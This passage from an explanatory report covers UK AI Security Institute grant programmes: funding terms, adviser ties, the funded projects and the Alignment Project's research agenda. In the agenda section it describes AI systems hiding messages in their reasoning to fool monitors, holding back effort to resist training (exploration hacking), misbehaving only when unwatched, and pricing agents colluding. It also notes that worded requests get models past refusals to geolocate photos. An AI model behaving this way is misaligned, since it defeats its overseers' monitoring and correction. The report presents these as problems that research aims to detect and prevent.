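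The 800 or so applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government. Without the number of applications from each country, it is impossible to say whether applicants from the other 34 did worse than average. At a success rate of 7.5 per cent, a country that sent only five applications would most likely win no awards.

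### Decisions after the planned date

AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November 2025, but the public announcement came on 20 February 2026. Some winners may well have heard in November, since funders often delay announcing awards until agreements are signed and may wait for a suitable occasion, in this case an AI summit in India.

But AISI had probably not settled the whole list by then. On 27 November, eight days after the planned deadline, Irving was still appealing for money to fund about 100 promising projects. In February, OpenAI said its grant would add projects to the current round, which also suggests that some applicants had to wait for donors. The delay may have been worthwhile for them, because AISI would have had to reject more of them for lack of money if it had kept to the timetable.

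The original plan to start projects within about two weeks of a signed agreement would have been awkward for universities, because a professor who wins a grant usually has to advertise for a postdoctoral researcher and wait for that person to arrive. When applicants raised this, AISI agreed that they could build recruitment into their plans and said it would try to accommodate a later start, such as March 2026.

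It recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but was flexible about this too. The ELLIS Institute, a German centre for AI research, reports a grant from DSIT that pays five researchers to work full time for two years.

### Reports and payment

Alignment Project grants funded by DSIT or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) use a standard, non-negotiable funding agreement, while other funders may use their own. AISI's website listed the deadline for applicants to sign as one week, but its application guidance listed it as two. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

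The amount of reporting depends on the size and length of the project. AISI expected it to typically include a monthly call with the research sponsor and agreed financial and non-financial measures. The sponsor, who helped select the outline and write the proposal, therefore stays involved during the project. If all 60 projects follow this pattern, AISI's researchers and their colleagues would hold 60 calls a month.

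At the end, the recipient submits a report on its findings and outputs, and the Alignment Project team checks it against the agreed outcomes. The outputs can be papers, software, experiments or prototypes. If a team can't finish, it must tell AISI, and after a review the funder may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Recipients own any intellectual property they develop but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it, which the project can pass on to others.

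Grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries, computing licences, travel and a share of overheads such as rent. They do not cover lobbying, staff training or equipment mainly for use after the project ends.

A large university will hardly notice that its grant arrives monthly in arrears, because it pays thousands of people every month from its own funds, but a small non-profit may find this difficult. Suppose a charity wins £240,000 for a one-year project that costs £20,000 a month, mostly in salaries. If the first payment arrives a month after the charity sends in its report for the first month, it will have spent £40,000 before it receives the first £20,000. It will stay between one and two months behind until the project ends, and a missed milestone could widen the gap because salaries would still be due.

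The charity therefore needs about £40,000 in reserve, or a lender, to accept a grant that nominally covers all of its costs. AISI can make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances and case by case. The check on applicants' finances makes this harder, because the organisations that most need an advance are also the most likely to look unstable. A larger host organisation can solve the problem by receiving the grant and paying the researchers, though the smaller group loses some independence.

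The terms in the Challenge Fund's official notice are much harsher. The notice allows for part payments during a project but does not guarantee them. Without them, the UK AI Security Institute would pay only after approving the final report, so a non-profit with the maximum grant of £200,000 would have to spend the whole sum before receiving anything. Many small organisations could not afford this. Monthly payment, as on the *Grants* page, makes accepting a grant possible for those with modest reserves.

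### The expert advisers

The Alignment Project has an advisory board of seven researchers. The UK government lists them as follows:

| Adviser | Position |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the AI institute Mila |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Research director for resilience at the Simons Institute, UC Berkeley |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University |
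| Sydney Levine | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |
| Andrea Lincoln | Assistant professor of computer science at Boston University |
| Marcelo Mattar | Assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University |
| Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control |

Descriptions of the board's role vary. AISI states on the project's website that the board will "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. At the launch, the UK government called the project "guided by" the board, and Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) repeated the phrase. In February 2026, ministers described the project as "led by" the board, which is probably loose wording, since AISI leads it. Schmidt Sciences (2025), one of the philanthropic partners, expected the board to guide "strategy and vision".

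None of these descriptions gives the advisers a vote on individual proposals, and AISI did not mention the board when it explained the stages of selection to applicants. An adviser could still have sat on the assessment panel or served as an expert reviewer, because the published guidance does not name the people in those roles. Advisers may also help projects after the awards, since AISI offers recipients support from researchers, some of whom are on the board.

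### Ties between advisers, staff and grantees

Bengio, who advises the programme, also helps to run one of the organisations it funds. LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI systems, received one of the 60 grants. In January 2026, a month before the awards, LawZero (2026) listed him as co-president, scientific director and a member of its board of directors.

In its announcement of the awards, AISI described LawZero as a non-profit founded by Bengio but did not mention that he was an adviser. The government's release on the same awards named him as an adviser but did not mention LawZero.

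Irving is also connected with LawZero. He has a profile page on its website (LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*), and LawZero's *Team* lists him as AISI's chief scientist in a group made up mostly of researchers from other organisations. Neither page includes a role for him at LawZero, whether he is paid, or when he was added to the list. He may only give occasional scientific advice. His connection is arguably more relevant to selection than Bengio's, because Irving is known to have reviewed applications and Bengio is not.

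The other documented ties involve a donor, Schmidt Sciences. When it joined the coalition, it stated that it had funded Kolter's work and Bengio's research on AI safety. It was also among the backers who gave LawZero about $30 million at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). So LawZero received a grant from a programme that one of its donors supports and its founder advises.

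The systemic grants had a similar overlap. The Alan Turing Institute was a programme partner, and three of its researchers won a grant to study disinformation during security incidents. The UK AI Security Institute named EPSRC and Innovate UK as the leaders of the evaluation and gave the Turing Institute no part in judging proposals.

AISI promises to consider conflicts of interest but has published very little else about how it handles such ties. Its guidance, its answers to applicants and its page on the advisers contain no definition of a conflict, no register of interests, and no rule on when an adviser or reviewer must withdraw. AISI may have internal rules, as government departments usually do.

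None of this is evidence of favouritism. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the world, and LawZero would have been a serious candidate in any open competition for alignment research. In a field this small, a ban on grants to organisations with ties to an adviser or reviewer would exclude many of the best applicants, or leave the programme with advisers who know little about the subject. The usual solution is for them to declare their interests and leave the room when a proposal from their own organisation comes up. AISI may have done this with LawZero, but it has not said so in its announcement or guidance.

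## What the systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund supported

The systemic safety grants funded research on the effects of using AI in hospitals, courts, workplaces, phone networks and public debate. The Challenge Fund mostly supported research on the models themselves and their safeguards. The institute has named all 20 recipients of the systemic grants. The only publicly confirmed recipient of the Challenge Fund is a charity that tested how chatbots respond to extremist ideas.

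### When a model passes its tests and still causes harm

The AI Security Institute asked researchers on the systemic safety grants to study how AI interacts with its social, economic and technical surroundings, and to develop ways of keeping it safe and predictable at scale. It did so because model tests measure how often a model gives a wrong or dangerous answer under conditions the tester chose, but can't measure what a hospital, court or company does with the answer. Doctors may trust a tool too much, a firm may lay off the people who could have spotted the AI's mistakes, and two systems that behave well separately may behave badly together.

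Hospitals are a good example because they already use language models widely. Arnett reports in the trade magazine *24x7* that American health systems use them for documentation, messaging and parts of clinical decisions. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026.

Suppose a model turns a patient's hospital notes into a discharge letter for the family doctor. In tests, it makes a serious mistake in one letter out of 200, such as listing a blood thinner that the ward had stopped. The hospital accepts this because a doctor will check every letter. The hospital sends 400 letters a day, so the model makes about two serious mistakes a day. At first the doctors compare each letter with the notes and catch nine mistakes in ten, so about one wrong letter gets out every five days.

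After a few months of mostly good letters, the doctors start to skim them and catch only half of the mistakes. The hospital now sends out one wrong letter a day, five times as many as before, although the model is as accurate as it was in its test. If the supplier then releases an update that doubles the error rate on this hospital's notes, the number rises to two a day. If a patient with a wrong letter comes back, the model may treat that letter as part of the record and repeat the mistake, so the next doctor sees two documents that agree.

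By now the failure is the institution's as much as the model's. The committee approved an older version of the tool. Staff who discover a wrong prescription will probably report a medication error without mentioning the software. If 50 hospitals use the same product and each sends about two wrong letters a day, about 100 go out daily, but each hospital sees only its own.

These numbers are invented, but American hospitals seem poorly placed to notice such a problem. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84 per cent of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10 per cent kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinics. A hospital without an inventory may not find out that one of its tools has changed. Many hospitals also never deliberately chose the AI they use, because it arrived inside the records software they already had.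 British hospitals buy technology differently, so the percentages may not apply to them.

One of the systemic grants funded work on this problem through CLIO (Clinical LLM, or large language model, Integration and Oversight), a project led by Haris Shuaib of the health software company Newtons Tree. A hospital could count how often doctors correct the model's letters, but a fall in corrections could mean either that the model has improved or that the doctors have stopped checking the letters. To tell the two apart, someone has to compare a sample of approved letters with the notes. CLIO has no known publication, so it isn't clear whether Shuaib's team took this approach.

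### The 20 awards

The UK AI Security Institute published its seven themes and its 20 awards as separate lists. The table assigns each award to a theme based on its project title, though a few projects would fit more than one.

| Theme | Awards | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Safer AI decisions | 1 | Choices with no single best answer (Oxford) |
| Workers | 3 | Operators' skills (King's College London and two robotics firms); risk training for union members (Queen Mary); AI in the public sector (Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin) |
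| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | Disinformation in security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); AI agents that assess information (Oxford, McGill and Mila) |
| High-stakes domains | 7 | Clinical language models (Newtons Tree); investment (Edinburgh); judicial decisions (Ulster); synthetic data for self-driving vehicles (Coventry); high-hazard industries (Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square); learning from incidents (Nottingham); resilience and accountability (East Anglia and Sussex) |
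| AI infrastructure | 3 | Agents that operate computers (Oxford); confidential use of models (Imperial College London); agents in telecoms (Leeds) |
| Privacy | 2 | Locating people from photos (Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology); smart wearables (Glasgow and Edinburgh) |
| Interaction between AI agents | 2 | Competition and cooperation in games (Edinburgh); cooperation in groups of agents (King's College London) |

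*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of several systems of AI governance, claims that the institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" took civil society's concerns out of its scope. The awards don't fit that description very well, since they cover training for trade unionists, privacy, and local councils' use of AI. But applications opened in October 2024, four months before the name changed, so the awards may reflect the institute's earlier priorities more than its later ones.

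### Disinformation after attacks and disasters

The project at the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how people use AI to spread falsehoods after attacks and riots and during wars. Stockwell (2025) described it as part of the systemic grants programme and gave some early findings in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions.

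Within 24 hours of the Southport murders in 2024, users were sharing xenophobic songs and cartoons that appeared to be AI-generated. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, users ran blurry FBI pictures of a person of interest through AI tools to sharpen them. The tools added false details, and in some versions changed the shape of the person's face. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, described several AI-generated videos as real. Some showed missile strikes on Israeli cities, where civilians were looking for information about safe areas.

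Only the Southport material fits what most people mean by AI disinformation. Many users who sharpened the FBI pictures may have wanted to help, and people asked Grok to find out what was true. A test of whether an image generator refuses to make hateful cartoons would have missed both problems. Intersec (2026), a security magazine, also warned that edited pictures could lead people to identify, accuse or target the wrong person in a future incident.

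Stockwell promised a report for early 2026, and the one CETaS published on the same subject that February almost certainly came from the grant. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reported that the researchers thought the government's crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale of these threats, and that they asked for a separate strategy for AI. They also found that money was the main motive behind some of the AI-driven fake news after Southport. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reported that they wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to address this in its consultation on fraudulent advertising. This is practical because a regulator may find it easier to cut off advertising income than to judge thousands of posts during a riot.

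The evidence for how much harm the content did is weaker. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* gives the report's headline count. Counting the crises in which researchers found such material shows that it is common, but not that it made any of them worse. Stockwell also cited another group's finding that, during the riots after the Southport murders, users were three times as likely to view violent, xenophobic AI material as content made without AI. This compares violent AI content with non-AI content in general, so viewers may have been attracted by the violence rather than the use of AI. The viewing data also doesn't show whether anyone who saw the material went on to riot.

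There is little evidence on remedies either, as Stockwell acknowledged. He suggested building fact-checking into messaging apps, and cited a service on the Taiwanese app LINE that handled more than 230,000 queries during the COVID-19 pandemic. This suggests that people will use such a service, but it doesn't show that the service changes what they believe.

### Finding where a photo was taken

The best-documented result of the systemic grants is a measurement of how well AI models can work out where a photo was taken. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models that accept both images and text. They acknowledge funding from the systemic grant PRIV-LOC and from Responsible AI UK, another British programme.

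The team removed the location data from each image and used the same prompt to ask every model for its best guess at the country, city, neighbourhood and exact spot, with coordinates and reasons. They then measured how far each guess was from the true location. The images came from four existing collections: 1,000 pictures chosen to resemble social media posts, two sets of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr (one of 237 and one of 3,000), and a random sample of 500 street views from around the world.

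The table gives results for five of the models. The city scores and failure rates are averages over all four collections. A failure is a refusal or an answer without usable coordinates.

| Model | Within 1 km, social-media-style photos | Within 1 km, larger Flickr set | Correct city | Failed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 61% | 19.1% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 60% | 12.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
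| o3 (OpenAI) | 37% | 11.8% | 41.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 36% | 6.9% | 29.0% | 0% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 24% | 7.9% | 37.8% | 61.4% |

The models did far worse on street views. GPT-4.1 again came first, but it located only 11.6 per cent of them to within 100 km. Grainge and colleagues point out that this pattern is close to the opposite of what society would want. Disaster relief and environmental monitoring need a model that can recognise an ordinary road anywhere in the world, while a stalker needs one that can locate a holiday photo.

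The 61 per cent figure needs some caution. About 85 per cent of the social-media-style pictures contain text, so the models could often read a shop sign or a street name, and they would probably do worse on a photo taken in a bedroom. The team may also have used only 100 of the 1,000 pictures, because every score for this collection is a whole number, while the scores for the other collections have decimals. If so, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide for GPT-4.1's lead over Claude to be meaningful, though both models are still clearly separated from Qwen.

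The low scores of o3 and o4-mini are not very reassuring, because both models often declined to answer but still named the right city more often than Claude 3.7 did. If o4-mini's failures to answer were spread evenly over the four collections and the team counted them as misses, it was within 1 km on about 62 per cent of the social-media-style photos for which it gave coordinates. It was probably about as capable as GPT-4.1 but declined to answer more often.

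*Hiding in Plain Sight*, by a separate Chinese team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that carefully worded requests could get commercial models to answer every time, so a model's refusal to locate a photo is weak protection. The team proposes changing the photo before its owner posts it, in ways too subtle for people to notice but enough to mislead a model. In tests on five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the share of photos placed within 1 km to below 5 per cent. The PRIV-LOC project's title mentions both assessing and mitigating the risk, but the 2025 paper covers only the assessment and ends with a general call for safeguards.

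### Learning from AI failures

In the hospital example, no one could see that 50 hospitals had the same problem. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won a grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from such incidents. His earlier paper, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, used air crash investigation as a model ("tin kickers" is a nickname for the investigators). It gave two examples of hidden faults: a bias in a widely used diagnostic system, which could affect the care of many patients, and a weakness in how self-driving vehicles perceive the road, which could regularly endanger people without anyone noticing.

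After a plane crash, investigators look for every cause they can find, such as a worn part, a confusing instrument or a tired crew, and publish what they learned so other airlines can avoid the same accident. People are more willing to talk to them because they don't decide who should pay or go to prison. This is hard to copy for AI because someone first has to notice that there is an incident to investigate. A plane crash is obvious, but an AI's error in a discharge letter looks like any other clerical mistake.

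That makes the rules for reporting very important. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, covers choices such as whether reporting should be compulsory, whether people can report anonymously, and whether to include near misses. Including near misses would make a large difference in the hospital, where the doctors catch nine mistakes for every one that gets out while they are still checking carefully. A system that collects only cases of harm would miss at least nine tenths of the evidence, and wouldn't collect much until the checking had got worse. But busy doctors won't fill in a form for every correction, so the software would have to record near misses.

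*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes Britain as having no effective system for reporting AI incidents, so there is plenty of room for such work there. Macrae's crash investigation paper is groundwork for the grant rather than a result of it.

### Cooperation, collusion and hard choices

Two of the grants funded more basic research on how AI systems make decisions. Yali Du of King's College London is evaluating how groups of AI agents cooperate, and a team in Edinburgh is studying agents in competitive and cooperative games. The institute wanted to know whether agents could collude without any designer intending it.

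Two shops might each let an AI agent set the price of the same product. If both charge a high price, each earns £10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns £15 that day, but the other agent responds by cutting its own price, and from then on each shop earns £5. After three days, the agent that undercut has made £25, when it would have made £30 by keeping its price high. Both agents may therefore learn to keep prices high without communicating, and customers will pay as if the shops had formed a cartel, even though testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong.

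Cooperation between agents is sometimes useful. The Leeds grant studies agents that run neighbouring parts of a phone network, which should share capacity when one part is overloaded. A useful evaluation has to take into account who benefits from cooperation, because the same skill that keeps the network running could also keep prices high.

At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang received a grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Chang is known for arguing that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". For example, a patient might have to choose between an operation that offers a longer life and a drug that offers a more comfortable one, and be unable to say that either is better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly shorter hospital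 stay for the operation, should settle the choice. Most people would still find it just as hard, so the options were not equally good.

This is a problem for AI systems that score each option with a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so such a system cannot represent parity. It will recommend the operation because of the shorter stay or a rounding error, and present that recommendation with as much confidence as when one treatment is plainly better. A system that could recognise parity might instead leave the decision to the patient. But it is difficult to tell parity from ordinary uncertainty, which more information would resolve, and a system that handed over every uncertain case would be of little use to a doctor.

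### The Challenge Fund's four areas

The Challenge Fund was closer to the institute's own work on models than the systemic safety grants were. The institute's official call, *AISI Challenge Fund*, lists four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

- *Safeguards* are protections against misuse. A researcher might test whether a user can trick the hospital's model into explaining how to poison someone.
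- *Control* would limit the harm the model could do if it turned out not to be aligned.
- *Alignment* is about what the model has learned to aim for. The hospital wants accurate letters, but a model trained on doctors' approval may learn to write letters that doctors approve quickly.
- *Societal resilience* is about whether the hospital, and the health service around it, can cope when the model fails.

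Of the Challenge Fund's four areas, only societal resilience has much in common with the systemic grants. The other three would apply even to a model that nobody had yet used, while most of the systemic projects start from a particular workplace, industry or group of people. The fund was also an early source of money for alignment research, launching almost five months before the Alignment Project opened. According to the UK government, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety at the fund's launch.

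The AI Security Institute reported in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that it had received over a hundred applications in the first three months, and that it had changed the programme after applicants asked for it to be clearer, faster and more accessible. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts.

The institute does not appear to have published a list of recipients, and only one has been confirmed so far. Its *Grants* page names none, and neither do the March and July notices on Contracts Finder. Both notices give 1 April 2026 as the start and end of the contract, which is presumably a placeholder. Some recipients may appear in the government's general data on grants, and others may acknowledge the fund when they publish.

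### Chatbots and extremist ideas

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London charity that studies extremism, used a Challenge Fund grant to test whether chatbots draw people further into extremist beliefs. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), which acknowledges the grant, describes a private conversation with a chatbot as a closed loop because nobody else is there to object.

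The researchers tested ten chatbots. Six were mainstream general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. Three were companion chatbots, marketed for friendship or romance: Character.ai, Replika and Nomi. The tenth was Arya, from the fringe platform Gab.ai. The researchers wrote prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, some prompts imitated a person meeting extremist ideas for the first time, some a person who already believed them, and some a person moving towards harmful action. They collected about 1,800 responses and coded each for the type of response, the kind of harm and the level of risk on a scale from one to five.

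Of Arya's 180 responses, 162 were high-risk. One in 30 of the mainstream systems' responses was high-risk, or about 54 of some 1,620 if each system gave the same number. More than half of the mainstream systems' responses challenged or redirected the user. Companions were riskier than general-purpose chatbots, and the most common harm in the riskier answers was endorsing a conspiracy theory rather than encouraging violence. Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations.

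Two results should worry developers more than Arya, which few people would expect to be safe. The average risk score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, and the systems did not become noticeably more careful when the prompts moved closer to violence. The study is a good use of a grant because it detected the rise in risk during a conversation, which a test with one question and one answer, like the institute's own test of criminal misuse, can't do.

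The researchers conclude that a system's design matters more than what the user writes. The contrast between Arya and the rest supports this, but it is an extreme case, and the researchers could not see how any company had trained its model. They also set up the companions to act as friends, so the results may not hold for other characters. A score of 2.1 is still low on a five-point scale. Most importantly, the users were scripted, so the study can't show whether such conversations lead to real-world action. Dukić and colleagues accept that there is little data on this.

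They want the British government to bring standalone chatbots under its online safety rules, and they want companies to test longer conversations. The findings have since drawn a little public interest. In July 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Highlighting ISD research on AI chatbots and radicalisation risks* (2026) reported that the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion had written about them. The grant was worth at most £200,000, or 4 per cent of the £5 million fund, so we can learn very little about the fund as a whole from one good report.

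### Were the grants too small?

The systemic programme may have spread its money too thinly. The institute gave each project up to £200,000 and expected results over 12 months. After university overheads, that pays for perhaps one or two researchers for a year, and seven of the 20 projects split the work between two or three organisations. Most sectors got a single project, so if the one on judicial decisions produced nothing, the institute would learn almost nothing about courts.

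For some of the subjects, the short timetable is a bigger problem than the money. In the hospital example, the doctors' checking declined over several months. To observe this, a research team would need to find a willing hospital, obtain ethical approval and access to patient records, measure how carefully doctors check at the start, and measure it again later. The preparation could easily use up the year before the team could observe any decline. The same is true of studies of workers who lose skills or judges who come to rely on software.

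The case for seed grants is that in 2024 nobody knew which of these subjects would matter. If each project has a one in ten chance of finding something important enough to pursue, twenty small projects have an 88 per cent chance of at least one such finding. Four projects of £1 million each would cost the same, but each would need a 41 per cent chance of success to match that. More money improves a project's chances, but probably not fourfold when the main uncertainty is whether the problem exists. Small grants also bring in people who have never worked on AI safety, such as specialists in industrial accidents, who might not commit five years of their career to it.

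This calculation assumes that researchers on a small project can recognise an important finding, and that someone will then fund further work on it. The government seemed to accept the need for further funding in May 2024, when it pledged more money for the most promising proposals.

The known results suggest that small grants work for projects that don't need permission from a hospital or a court and don't have to wait for an institution to change. Southampton's team ran existing photo collections through models that anyone can use, the Turing researchers collected examples already circulating online, and ISD wrote prompts and coded the answers. For research like this, £200,000 and a year can be enough, and speed is an advantage because the models go out of date quickly.

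The objection is therefore right about part of the portfolio. The institute could have kept the small grants for measuring models and collecting cases, and spent the rest on two or three longer studies inside real institutions, starting with a hospital. It would have covered fewer sectors but had a better chance of answering the question that made the programme different from model testing.

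## The research the Alignment Project asked for

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the Alignment Project's scope with two questions. How can people stop an AI system from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if it attempts them? And how can they design systems that don't attempt such actions?

The first question is the subject of AI control. The second is alignment itself, and it takes up most of the research agenda.

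AISI sorted the agenda by academic discipline and advised readers to skip to their own, so a cryptographer would find specific problems in cryptography. Applicants could also propose work that wasn't on the agenda, as long as it addressed one of the two questions.

### Eleven areas

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) lists eleven areas, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. AI control comes last, but AISI also includes questions about control in the project website's pages on cognitive science, benchmarks and post-training. The other ten areas mostly concern alignment, and each contains at least one problem that a specialist could start on without a background in AI safety.

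A company can read everything its AI system writes, including its reasoning, to check for harmful plans. This fails if the system can hide messages in ordinary text, a practice called steganography. A model might write "big" for a one and "large" for a zero. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks whether there is a mathematical limit to how much a model can hide in natural language, and whether paraphrasing its output would reliably destroy the hidden message. With the answers, companies would know how far to trust this kind of monitoring.

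Most of UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other, but another research problem it describes is how to make informal arguments precise enough for a machine to check. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times. An engineer might argue that both fail together only once in a million times, but this assumes the failures are unrelated, and it is badly wrong if the same trick defeats both. Much of what anyone can say about the inside of a large model rests on informal arguments like this one, because proofs are rarely available.

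In 2015, Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know everything an employee might do can get the best guaranteed return by paying a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the employee can't do anything severely harmful, such as sabotage, and nobody should assume this of a powerful AI agent. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* therefore asks economists what the best arrangement is when a safer system is also less useful.

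If a model does something dangerous once in ten million answers, a test with a million questions has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, but there will be about a hundred failures in a billion answers to real users. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* includes the problem of estimating the probability of failures too rare to measure by random sampling. This matters for alignment because a system that wanted to evade its supervisors might misbehave only in the few cases where it expected them to miss it.

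Learning theory is the study of what a system learns from its training. Many patterns of behaviour fit the same training examples equally well but differ on other inputs, so two models that behave identically in training can behave differently in use. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether a few measurable quantities could show, during training, which pattern a model will end up with. If so, a developer could step in before paying for the whole run or releasing a deceptive model.

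Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, so it can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries. A system could therefore resist change by never showing its best work, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that when two systems train against each other, this could be detected by freezing one and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen system had been holding back, the opponent should find weaknesses to exploit. If the frozen system's score hardly falls, it was probably doing its best.

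The questions for cognitive scientists concern the people who rate AI answers during training. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all tend to favour confident prose, voting doesn't help, and the model learns to write confident prose. One problem in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* is whether giving more weight to raters who are sure of their answers would help.

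Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and some have built simple lie detectors from its internal activity, but it isn't clear what these detectors respond to. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether they pick up an intention to deceive or something that often goes with it, such as the model's estimate of what the user believes. A model also needs that estimate to correct a user's honest mistake, so a detector that responds to it would flag a truthful answer.

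The last two areas before control are closer to ordinary machine learning. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks, among other things, for a test of how well an automated judge can rate research advice, with scores that don't simply rise as models get better at mathematics and programming. Without such a test, a company could mistake a more capable model for better supervision. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* covers techniques that refine a model after its main training. One of them, consistency training, uses no human labels and rewards the model for answers that fit together and don't contradict each other. In a 2025 experiment, it nearly matched training on human labels. AISI wants to know whether it would also correct a model that started out misaligned, which is doubtful because a set of lies can also be consistent.

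The eleven areas overlap quite a lot. The questions on consistency training appear almost word for word under both reinforcement learning and post-training, and hidden triggers for bad behaviour appear under both cryptography and complexity. AISI described some areas in much more detail than others. It warned applicants not to read this as a ranking, because its teams had written most about what they already worked on, which is why debate appears in so many places.

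### Turning a safety case into a list of problems

In May 2025, before the fund opened, UK AISI's Alignment Team explained how it finds questions like these. The team sketches a safety case for a proposed alignment method, tries to describe each gap in the evidence as a problem in an existing field, and looks for people it can fund to solve that problem.

This is meant to fix a coordination problem. The most useful thing for one researcher to do depends on what the others are doing, and the connections are hard to see. According to the team, researchers therefore drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter more. With a sketch, a mathematician can see which results the argument needs, and several groups can work at the same time.

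The team began with honesty because many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deception. An honest system would also be useful for other safety work, because people could ask it whether a proposed action would cause harm. The first full sketch was for debate, and a developer would have to defend all four of its main claims. The last column of the table lists areas of the agenda with related questions.

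| Claim | How it could fail | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well | A debater holds back its best arguments | Reinforcement learning, learning theory |
| The game rewards correct answers | A false argument is too hard to refute, or human judges share a bias | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
| The system behaves similarly after its release | Real use differs from training | Learning theory, interpretability |
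| Being correct most of the time is safe enough | A single wrong answer does great harm | Learning theory |

A problem under the third claim, which the team calls "eliciting bad contexts", shows how the division works. The task is to find a situation in which a given model would behave badly, if one exists. An interpretability researcher can work on this without knowing anything about debate, and can easily check a proposed answer by putting the model in the situation and seeing what it does. Meanwhile, someone working on debate can assume that the problem has a solution and work on the rest. That is a large assumption for now. In *eliciting bad contexts*, the team listed several promising approaches and admitted that none of them worked yet.

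A reader who commented on the team's post doubted that debate would succeed, though he thought many of its subproblems would be useful anyway. He also thought some subproblems were no smaller than the original problem, and his main example was systematic human error. He argued that with a detailed enough account of human judgement, every error is systematic, and defining systematic error becomes as large a task as the whole alignment problem.

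The team replied with a narrower version. A mathematician could assume that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, instead of describing human error. The debate would then have to detect whether errors on that scale could reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if so. This still requires a strong assumption about people, as the team conceded, but a theorist can start working on it.

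### How debate works

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to judge AI work that people can't check directly because it is too difficult, costly or long. Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person, and training rewards whichever system wins. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a lie when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

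*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a large change to a piece of software, and another claims that a function in the code returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function to show that it works. The second objects to one step, which relies on a library (code that somebody else wrote), and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check that in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

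Each round of debate narrows the dispute. If the debaters split a claim in two each round and pursue only one half, after ten rounds they reach one of 1,024 small claims, and the judge has to check only that one.

A disputed computation illustrates the mathematics. Suppose Alice claims that a program will produce a certain result after 1,024 steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice writes down what the computer's memory will contain after 512 steps. She has made two smaller claims, one about each half of the run. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice writes down the memory at its midpoint, and they continue. After ten rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

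If Alice's original claim was false, at least one half must be false, whatever midpoint she invents. Bob can therefore keep picking a false half until he reaches a single false step. If her claim was true and she reports every midpoint honestly, both halves are true each time and Bob can't win.

Every extra round doubles the length of the computation the judge can check. Twenty rounds cover more than a million steps. A hundred rounds cover about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take a computer some 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second.

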